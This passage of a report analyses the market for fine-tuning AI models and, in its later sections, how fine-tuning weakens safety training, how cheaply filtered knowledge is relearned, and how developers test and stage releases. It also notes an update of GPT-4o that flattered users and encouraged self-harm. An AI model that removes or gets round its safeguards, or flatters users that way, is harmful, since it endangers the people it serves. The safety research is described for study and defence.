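A base developer can also avoid the problem by merging with the fine-tuner. The merged firm pays no internal fee, and it has no reason to restrict openness because its own application will not switch. In the example with *k* = 0.2, merging raises the two firms' joint profit from 27 to 51. But if experience has no effect (*k* = 0), merging reduces joint profit from 43 to 31, because the application can no longer move to the entrant's model, which is cheaper to adapt. Experience with a particular model probably matters a good deal for coding tools, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to make their own.

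Subsidies can have the opposite of their intended effect. They always helped customers in Qian and colleagues' analysis, but Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy for each use can make Defend more attractive to the incumbent than Dominate. For example, a subsidy of 0.5 may lead the incumbent to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The fine-tuner then pays 2.0 after the subsidy and gets a less open model. This happens only when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187, so a government should check how developers respond to a subsidy without assuming that it will do harm.

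### What developers of open models seem to gain

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examines why companies make their models open, using data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. It scores each model's openness on six features, including its weights, licence and training data, and counts how many developers built on the model each month between July 2023 and October 2025.

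They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Most of the return has to come later, when the base developer uses what fine-tuners have published or reported to improve its next model. When a hundred more developers built on a model, its next version tended to be about 0.05 better on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The base developer does the learning here, unlike in Xu and colleagues' analysis, where the fine-tuner does.

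Both estimates are shaky. Jamison and Yu set the costs of openness, which they did not observe, so that their calculations would match the openness developers had actually chosen. The "less than half" estimate depends on that step. The estimate for the next version comes from only 62 pairs of models.

Jamison and Yu had more data for their finding on adoption. Openness attracted fine-tuners to weaker models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and turned negative above about 0.43 on the same scale. The best model in the sample scored 0.575. They suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run, which makes downloadable weights less valuable. That would give developers a reason to open their weaker models and keep their best ones closed, as OpenAI has done.

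### OpenAI closes self-serve fine-tuning

In 2026 OpenAI also stopped selling hosted fine-tuning to most customers. It had launched the service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In a 2025 guide for businesses, it compared a standard GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

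OpenAI stopped new organisations from fine-tuning its models in May, then cut off customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and will end all new training jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January, along with every model that customers had tuned from them. A model tuned in the first days of January will therefore work for little more than a week. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice when it normally promises six, and that customers will have no hosted OpenAI model left to retrain on.

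OpenAI told developers by email that it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

This is plausible for some customers. A firm might get the format it wants by putting ten examples of 1,000 tokens each in every prompt. At the earlier rate of $25 an example, writing them would cost $250, compared with $125,000 for 5,000 training examples. The extra 10,000 tokens would add about 0.7 cents per request at the average price businesses pay for closed models, so the firm would have to send nearly 18 million requests before fine-tuning became cheaper. But a hospital that already has 5,000 good discharge letters avoids the writing cost, so fine-tuning could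 pay off much sooner.

Outside observers have offered other explanations, all of them inferences. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user suspected a chip shortage and expected no change until OpenAI had spare computing power. A user in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Neither had evidence, but both explanations are plausible because OpenAI has to keep old base models in service for the models tuned from them, and it can free the machines they run on only by retiring both. The two January dates are a week apart, which fits this account but would also fit a service that few people still used.

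OpenAI may also have partly caused the low demand itself. According to the first thread, customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini, so they could not tune GPT-5.5. A customer might well prompt a much better new model rather than tune an old one, even if tuning the new one would have worked best. OpenAI has not published figures that would separate a loss of interest in fine-tuning from a loss of interest in its older models.

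Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools. Voss argues that a few firms with their own specialists, such as Cursor, are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If so, a simple self-serve fine-tuning product suits neither group. The specialists want more control than it gives them, and Cursor chose an open-weight model to get it.

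Xu and colleagues' theory explains poorly why OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service. In their analysis, an incumbent restricts openness to avoid helping a rival. But hosted fine-tuning reveals very little to rivals, since the weights stay secret, and it ties customers down because they cannot take a tuned model elsewhere. The theory therefore implies that OpenAI should have kept the service. It also pairs less openness with a high fee, but Digital Matters reports that GPT-6 Luna, the replacement for the retired models, costs less per token than any of them, although some requests may still cost more because Luna reasons before it answers. Most likely, fine-tuning old models brought in too little to justify running them. OpenAI gave a similar reason but did not mention the cost of the machines.

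### What other companies offer

So far, other developers have not followed OpenAI. The table shows what some of the main suppliers offer fine-tuners. The entries for Google and Anthropic date from May 2026.

| Company | What it lets others modify |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hosted models, for existing customers until 6 January 2027; downloadable gpt-oss models |
| Google | Gemini, hosted on its Vertex AI service |
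| Anthropic | Claude, hosted by Amazon |
| Meta | Downloadable Llama models, but no weights for Muse Spark |
| Alibaba | Downloadable Qwen models, with paid hosting |
| Thinking Machines | Its own Inkling and other developers' open-weight models, hosted or downloaded |
| Together AI | Other developers' open-weight models, hosted |

The training services have been expanding while OpenAI withdraws. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that Tinker has added more than 20 models to the 14 it started with. The new ones include Kimi, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and the largest has a trillion weights. Since gpt-oss is OpenAI's, customers can still fine-tune an OpenAI model, though not one of its best. Thinking Machines has also cut its prices. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and promises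 customers that they will own the result.

Thinking Machines explains the market in almost the opposite way to OpenAI. It believes few businesses customised models because no service was flexible, reliable and cheap enough, and it says some of its customers have since trained models that beat the leading closed ones at their particular tasks. Each company's explanation suits what it sells. OpenAI earns money when customers use its newest models, however they adapt them. Training services such as Tinker and Together earn money when customers train models, so good open-weight base models, which are usually free to license, are a cheap complement to what they sell.

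### Asking for credit: the Kimi K2.5 licence

The developers of those free models need some kind of return. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 is a compromise between giving the model away and charging for it. It is the permissive MIT licence, widely used for open-source software, with one added condition. A company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in the interface of any commercial product or service that uses the model, or a modified version of it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Smaller companies can download the model, fine-tune it and sell the result without paying Moonshot or displaying the model's name.

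The thresholds make commercial sense. A start-up with a thousand customers has little to offer Moonshot and might choose another model if it had to pay, while a product with 100 million users can make Moonshot famous. The condition takes effect only if the product succeeds, so it places no burden on a fine-tuner that is still choosing a base model. A large company that does not want to advertise its supplier also has a reason to negotiate a private agreement, for which Moonshot can charge.

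But the condition is hard to enforce, because Moonshot first has to find out that a product contains its model. Users noticed the references to Kimi in Composer 2. The condition also does little for Moonshot when a company uses a model internally, as DoorDash does to review code, since no customer would see the name displayed. Nor does displaying the name fund pretraining. Some Chinese developers now require separate agreements with large commercial users, which suggests that they want more than credit.

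## What a fine-tuner still owns when everyone can fine-tune

When any firm can run the same fine-tuning job for a few hundred dollars, none can earn a lasting profit from the job alone. A fine-tuner needs something that its rivals and the developer of its base model cannot easily copy, such as private data, tests written by experts, an established product or a low cost of running the model. Thomson Reuters, Harvey and Cursor have each published enough about their models for readers to judge how long such advantages last. All three started from Chinese open-weight models in 2026 and spent far more than a few hundred dollars.

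### Private data

Thomson Reuters sells legal, tax and news information. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how it turned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a finished assistant, into a model for professional work. The company trained the model on more text, then used preference tuning and reinforcement learning, updating all the weights. This took three months, no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and at most 368 Nvidia B200 processors.

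The result, Thomson-1.0-Large, averaged 78.5% on a broad set of tests, up from 73.0% for the original Qwen model. The best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 79.5%. Thomson's programming score fell from Qwen's 43.9% to 39.9%. On the legal tests, where every model had the same tools, Thomson and Opus were nearly level at 78.4% and 78.3%.

In another comparison, the Thomson model could search the company's licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic could search the web. Experts who did not know which model wrote each answer preferred Thomson's in 54% to 64% of legal comparisons, depending on the competing model, and the competing model's in 26% to 33%. The margins were narrower on general questions, where the databases help less. The two comparisons measure different things, but together they suggest that in law the databases gave Thomson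 Reuters a bigger advantage over closed models than the tuning did.

A rival would have to license those databases or compile and edit its own, and keep them up to date as courts issue new rulings. But any model can be connected to the databases, so Thomson Reuters could sell much the same advantage on top of Claude or GPT without tuning anything. The tuned weights are easier to imitate, because rivals can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Thomson Reuters has published the weights of its smaller model, Thomson-1.0-Small, so it presumably does not consider those weights a main asset.

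The private data often belong to the fine-tuner's customers. *Tenet Research Preview* reports that Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, used no customer data to train its Tenet model. In a separate experiment, Harvey and a partner trained a small Qwen model on an invented law firm's files, storing part of the firm's knowledge in the model's weights and part in written notes. The tuned model was competitive with leading models on the tasks and cost 90% less per query. If this works as well on real files, a law firm will own the scarce input, its data, and can hire whichever company tunes models most cheaply. Harvey would then be one of many equal fine-tuners, who earn nothing in the earlier example of a product worth 100.

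### Tests written by experts

In reinforcement learning, a good test is also training material, because it supplies the scores. Harvey and the hosting company Fireworks AI trained Tenet from Moonshot's Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. Each task contains a folder of client documents, a short request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, and a marking scheme averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model attempted each task eight times, and another model, Kimi 2.6, marked the attempts. The score rewarded each criterion met and each legal issue solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion.

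Fireworks AI reports that the original Kimi K3 met every criterion on 10.8% of tasks in a held-out part of Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, and that Tenet, the fine-tuned version, did so on 19.7%. Some of this gain may come from differences in how the two were tested. Vals, an outside testing firm, ran Kimi K3, while Harvey ran Tenet and gave it one extra tool. Harvey also attributes differences between its own benchmark results and those of outside testers, such as Artificial Analysis, to the software and the model used for grading.

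Other tests help separate the effect of training from that of the software used to run the model. On a corporate law test from Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data, Kimi K3 scored 58.8% and Tenet 74.0%. But the untuned Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's own software, so more than half of the 15-point gain did not come from training. On a contract negotiation test run in the test maker's standard software, the score rose from 49.3% to 55.5%, which is better evidence that the training itself helped. On Harvey's separate contracts benchmark, the gain was two percentage points, or about one more task out of 50.

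The tasks were probably expensive to write. If each one took a lawyer a working day at $100 an hour, the whole set would have cost $1.4 million. But a competitor with the money could commission a similar set. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey used its own lawyers and others supplied by Mercor and Snorkel, which also work for other AI companies. A base developer could commission tasks for law, medicine and accounting at once. Harvey has also published its benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks, which rivals can use as a model for their own.

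Tests are harder to copy when they come from work that outsiders cannot see. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a private test based on coding sessions by the company's own engineers. The typical request is 390 characters long, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code. In two widely used public tests, the requests are several times longer and the typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines. A rival could guess that real programmers write vague requests for large changes, but it would need its own record of such work to build an equally realistic test.

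### Customers and workflow

Cursor had many chances to see how people program with AI. By March 2026 it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). It based its training tasks on common uses of the product and trained Composer 2 with the same tools and prompts as in customers' sessions. The model could therefore learn behaviour that suits the product, such as when to search a customer's code and when to run a command.

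A newcomer with the same base model would lack Cursor's customers and its knowledge of what they ask for. But Anthropic and OpenAI have their own coding tools and can learn from their users. They can also design the model and the tool together from the start, whereas Cursor had to adapt a finished model.

Keeping the base model secret gave Cursor very little protection. VentureBeat reports that within hours of Composer 2's launch on 19 March, a developer known as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a server Fynn controlled and found the base model's identifier in a request. The Decoder instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss", and the technical report names it. Any competitor can start from the same weights, but it would still need Cursor's training tasks and enough computing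 power to get the same result.

Customers' habits make switching inconvenient, but rivals can make it easier. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that Cursor's product, now called Grok Build, can import a customer's settings from Claude Code and continue conversations begun in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. If competitors offer the same, an established coding tool will have to keep its users mainly by being better. Law firms may switch more slowly, since they also have to check a new supplier's security and retrain their staff.

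### Serving cost

A fine-tuner can also compete on price. At the prices The Decoder listed in March 2026, a programming job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output cost $1 on Composer 2, $5.50 on GPT-5.4 and $10 on Claude Opus 4.6. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, between Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 at 63.9%, although Cursor designed that test and trained Composer 2 for similar work.

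Much of the saving probably comes from the base model. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, and it uses only about 3% of its weights for each token. Tuning can reduce costs further by teaching the model to finish in fewer steps. Harvey rewarded Tenet for using fewer tokens, and the cost per task stayed almost flat, at $5.92 compared with $5.62 for Kimi K3. The cost per fully completed task is about $30 for Tenet and $52 for Kimi K3, though these figures are no more reliable than the benchmark scores behind them.

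Harvey avoids the closed developer's markup by owning its model, Tenet, but so does any rival that tunes an open-weight model. Harvey still pays for computing every time Tenet runs, so The Next Web is only partly right to argue that ownership turns Harvey's variable cost into a fixed one.

Developers of base models can respond by selling their own products below cost. Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could use $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor was also losing money on its consumer subscriptions, but made up for it with business contracts. A cheap model may therefore help a fine-tuner survive a price war, but the fine-tuner is unlikely to win one against a company that can absorb larger losses.

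### Few examples can still need a lot of computing

None of these companies did the kind of fine-tuning that costs a few dollars. The next table compares their training with the earlier example of a behavioural run on 5,000 short examples. The figures for Tenet and Thomson are the reported number of chips multiplied by the reported time. The figure for Composer 2 is based on a Cursor executive's statement that about a quarter of the final model's computing came from the base, and on the assumption that Kimi K2.5 needed as much computing as Kimi K2. Kimi K2.5 was a later version, so the true figure is probably higher.

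| Training run | Material | Weights trained | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural example | 5,000 short examples | Adapter or all | 2 |
| Tenet | About 1,750 legal tasks | Adapter | About 216,000 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, final run | Text, preference pairs and research tasks | All | At most 185,000 |
| Composer 2 | A large body of code, then coding tasks | All | About 6 million |

The runs used different chips, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Tenet had about a third as many examples as the behavioural run but used about 100,000 times as many chip-hours, on faster chips. Tenet's chip-hours would cost $432,000 at the earlier price of $2 an hour, which is probably too low for these chips.

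The difference arises because the model processes finished answers in the behavioural run but has to generate its own attempts at Harvey's tasks. Each finished answer is 1,000 tokens long, while a single attempt can exceed 100,000 as the model searches documents, takes notes and drafts a memo. Harvey counted more than 10,000 attempts in each training epoch, which makes over a billion tokens. Generating tokens one at a time also uses chips less efficiently than training on finished text. An adapter reduces the number of weights to train but does not shorten the attempts.

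A small dataset does not always make a training run cheap. Changing a model's tone takes little data and little computing. Teaching it a skill that customers will pay a lot for may also take little data, but it takes more computing because the model has to practise long tasks many times. This practice can add new abilities as well as make existing ones reliable. In Cursor's training, the model improved both on average and when the team counted the best of several attempts, so it was probably solving problems that it could not solve before.

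Most of the cost of developing a fine-tuned model may come from work other than the final training run. Chen and colleagues put the cost of that run at under $450,000 for Thomson-1.0-Large, and the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside suppliers and earlier experiments. They expect to reuse most of this work. Another company starting from the same Qwen weights would still have to spend much of the $40 million to match the model.

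This cost is a source of advantage, and probably a better one than any secret about how to tune. It keeps out small competitors but does little to keep out base developers, which already spend far more on training.

### Buying from a competitor

A fine-tuner that uses closed models may have to buy from companies that compete for its customers. Cursor resold access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while competing with their coding tools. Harvey has used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which is also one of its investors. A supplier that competes with its buyer can raise its price, keep its best model for its own product, or stop selling.

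In 2026, OpenAI came close to ending Cursor's access to its models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI used a contract clause that let it cancel if Cursor changed owners. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) set a shutoff date of 12 November and withheld OpenAI's next model, Astra, from Cursor. OpenAI said its reason was that Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, the SpaceX-owned developer of the Grok models, had violated them.

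The analyst firm IDC put more weight on competition. Its *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor's traffic contains many of OpenAI's answers to programming problems, which could help train Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them. Withdrawing OpenAI's models from Cursor would also have made Codex a more attractive place to use them. Both motives are plausible, and OpenAI could have had both.

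When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement restricts how the product's owner may use OpenAI's models and their answers. The agreement also brings Astra to the product.

A tuned open-weight model gives a company a fallback in such a dispute. Suppose its product earns 100 with a closed model and 80 with its own tuned model, after running costs. The closed developer can then charge at most 20, because above that the company would earn more with its own model. Without a usable alternative, the company could be charged up to 100. By this reasoning, Composer 2 could have been worth its cost even if most customers had kept choosing Claude or GPT.

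The company still depends on someone to release the next open-weight model, and the terms may tighten, as Moonshot's did with Kimi K3. Chen and colleagues argue that this dependence fades because a company can build each new model on its own previous one. That would protect Thomson Reuters from a change in Alibaba's policy, but if Thomson Reuters stopped adopting new base models, it would no longer benefit from other companies' pretraining.

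### Selling to a base developer

Cursor's owners sold the company to SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026. In April, SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The two companies jointly released Grok 4.5 in July, and SpaceX completed the purchase with its own shares on 14 August. On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build, a change that Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes as part of a wider rebuilding of the tool.

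Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Cursor brought in $608 million between SpaceX's purchase and the end of September, or about $4.7 billion a year. The $60 billion valuation is about 13 times that annual figure. A buyer that wanted only Composer's weights could have trained a similar model for a tiny fraction of the price, so most of the value must lie in the customers, the product and the staff.

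SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future service. Some of those awards may replace ones the employees already held, but their size suggests that SpaceX badly wanted them to stay. Skilled people are an insecure asset for a fine-tuner because they can leave and take much of what they know to a competitor.

The purchase also put Cursor's reputation for neutrality at risk. Ehsan writes that developers liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. SpaceX has kept other companies' models in the product and promises to keep offering a choice, but it now gains more when customers choose Grok. OpenAI threatened to leave as a direct result of the change of owner. If it had left, SpaceX's product would have lost access to a rival's models, which is the drawback that Xu and colleagues found in such mergers.

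Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, but it kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it. IDC suggests that Anthropic continued supplying Cursor because it wants access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, a fine-tuner's access to models can depend on deals between larger companies that it cannot influence.

The sale rewarded Cursor's shareholders, while Moonshot, which made the base model Composer 2 was built on, got only what its commercial partnership provided. Moonshot may also soon lose Cursor as a user. Cursor said 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, went into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports that Cursor was already training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the compute.

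## Who is able to keep a modified model safe

A fine-tuner has to check whether its model has become less safe, as well as whether it does the job better. Williams and colleagues point out that fine-tuners often lack the information about a base model that they would need to spot the risks they create, while base developers cannot predict every change that others will make.

The party legally obliged to prevent a harm may not be the one able to prevent it. A law can hold a hospital responsible for what its model tells patients, but the hospital cannot change how the base developer trained the model. The base developer could have left dangerous material out of the training data, whether or not any law required it to.

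A safeguard's value depends on whether it still works after someone changes the model, and on whether that person wanted to weaken it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write letters doesn't want to remove its safeguards, but other people may.

| Who acts | Safeguard | After ordinary fine-tuning | Against someone trying to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Training the model to refuse | Often weaker | Little protection |
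| Base developer | Leaving dangerous material out of training | Mostly intact | Adds some cost |
| Base developer or host | Screening hosted tuning jobs | Catches harmful examples but not side effects | Works only on the hosted service |
| Fine-tuner | Retesting and adding its own safeguards | Needs repeating after each change | Works only while the fine-tuner controls the weights |
| Host | Monitoring and blocking | Intact | Works only while the model stays with that host |

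### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's trained refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They gave the tuned model 330 requests prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's rules, and GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the answers its highest score for harmfulness. When the team mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the training data, the rate fell to 19.7%. With 1,000 such examples it was 22.1%, and the tuned models remained less safe than the original.

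Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training, or learning to be as helpful as possible may conflict with learning to refuse.

Harmless data can also cause problems in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, looked at harmful advice instead of refusals. They trained four open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on sets of about 1,000 examples of advice that was right in one setting but would be wrong in another. For example, researchers should usually keep their data so that others can check it, but an app should not keep its users' personal data without permission.

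| What the examples covered | What the test covered | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Risky behaviour, such as animals jumping off cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

This probably happens because the model represents the two kinds of question in much the same way, so training that changes its answers to one also changes its answers to the other. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, harmful answers became less common in most cases.

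The problem is easy to miss. An AI judge flagged fewer than 1% of the training examples, and the researchers removed those, so a host screening the data would have had little reason to stop the job. General safety tests did not reveal the problem either. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the tuned models gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time.

Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but about 50 examples of good privacy advice returned the rate of harmful privacy answers to its original level. A fine-tuner can therefore repair this kind of damage with very little data if it knows which topic is affected.

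Bakman and colleagues wrote their training examples and test questions in matching pairs, so most real datasets should do less harm. But they also found the effect in existing data. Training on 391 ordinary comparisons from Dolly, a public dataset, made models more likely to give unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random examples from it. If a hospital tunes a model on letters that properly pass a patient's details to the next doctor, the model might also become too willing to give those details to an employer. The hospital would discover this only by testing for it.

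### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A base developer can try to keep a model from ever learning about a dangerous subject by filtering material on it out of the pretraining data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that this works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple dispositions such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. One would expect this if fine-tuning changes dispositions easily but adds knowledge poorly.

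Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the filtering of training data on medicine because their models were too small to have truly dangerous abilities. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. With the finer filter, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. The model scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

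In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained with the finer filter also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This addresses a common worry that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject will not recognise the requests it should refuse.

Both kinds of filtering had larger effects on larger models. This is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

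Filtering is less effective against someone who trains the model on the missing subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this relearning harder by suppressing the subject during training. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed documents harder for the model to predict. The table shows how much medical text each model then needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. "Unlearning" means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject.

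| What the developer does | Tokens to relearn, 113 million weights | Tokens to relearn, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters out documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filters out documents, then applies unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filters out words and phrases | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filters out documents and suppresses the subject during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone, and the suppressed model lost little general ability. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about a seventh of the 15 million in the earlier example of a behavioural fine-tuning run. On medical test questions, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage over the finer filter by the end of the longest relearning runs.

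Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found the same weakness in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as other models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they removed viral proteins from the training data. On one test, predicting the effects of mutations, as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter was therefore selective, and its effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability at every size, for at most about $80 of computing.

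Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that it cost less than $100 to undo a filter that O'Brien and colleagues had applied to a language model with 6.9 billion weights, even though relearning took up to 305 million tokens. That is far more than in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, but the token counts are not directly comparable because the experiments used different subjects, filters and definitions of recovery.

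The price of computing is therefore a weak barrier. Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate for the language model assumes that someone already has a suitable dataset. They also note that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Filtering should protect best when the removed material is hard to obtain. It also protects well against accidents, since a hospital that trains a model on discharge letters will not teach it to design a pathogen.

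Casper and colleagues argue that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard inside a model, so developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome. Filtering the training data is still worthwhile by that standard, because it is harder to undo than unlearning or trained refusals. The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did, but it also removed many harmless documents.

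### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a version of this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training to make the open model less useful to attackers. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

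The removal therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but a model that succeeds at about four out of five tasks is still very capable.

The timing of the removal may partly explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the model inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

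Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than medicine is. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to find it first, just as an attacker does. Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training, which probably taught the model much of the same skill. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

Moonshot judges the result by comparison with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin adds that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If these figures are right, the release met Moonshot's standard.

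That standard loosens as other models improve, because each stronger closed model lets Moonshot release a more capable model of its own. Under it, open and closed models with the same capabilities also count as equally risky, even though the developer of a closed model can watch for attacks and block the people responsible, which Moonshot cannot do once people run its model on their own machines. Moonshot replies that open models help defenders too, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

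Its comparison covers the model as released and does not measure how much training would restore the lost skill. The experiments on medicine and proteins suggest that little training might be enough.

### Testing and staged release

A base developer can also modify its own model before release, in the ways it expects others to, and test the result. Casper and colleagues recommend this because a model that seems safe as released may behave differently after fine-tuning. These tests don't protect the weights, but the results can lead the developer to filter more training data or withhold the weights.

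Testing is most useful while the developer can still change its mind about releasing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined the model before the planned release of the weights. For K3.1 Pro, the planned gap between the hosted release and the release of the weights was 12 days, which is enough to run a standard set of tests but probably too little to repair a serious problem and test again.

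A developer has far fewer options once people have a model's weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can screen the data and test the tuned model, as Microsoft does. The privacy examples show why screening alone is not enough. However, it is hard to choose the right tests because the developer will not know every use the customer has in mind.

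### What the fine-tuner can add

The fine-tuner knows what its model is for and can test for the failures that matter in that use. A hospital can check whether its model protects patients' details and gives correct doses, and it can require a doctor to approve each letter. Qi and colleagues argue that a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, should invest in safety as the base developer did and should not assume that the original safeguards have survived.

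Repairing the model can take little work. Besides the 50 training examples that fixed the privacy problem, Bakman and colleagues tried putting good examples in the prompt, which almost eliminated the harmful answers in most cases. Just telling the model to pay attention to context was unreliable and sometimes made its answers worse.

The fine-tuner has to repeat these measures after each change to the model. If it publishes the weights, other people can change them, and the published weights don't include any filter that runs separately on the fine-tuner's servers.

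Fine-tuners also differ in how much they can do. Thomson Reuters has experts to write tests, while a small business may not know it needs any. A base developer can help by publishing its own safety tests and examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developer's licence could also require a modified model to pass certain tests before release. But Moonshot already has trouble finding out who uses its models, and it would have more trouble finding out who had skipped a test.

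### What the host can see and stop

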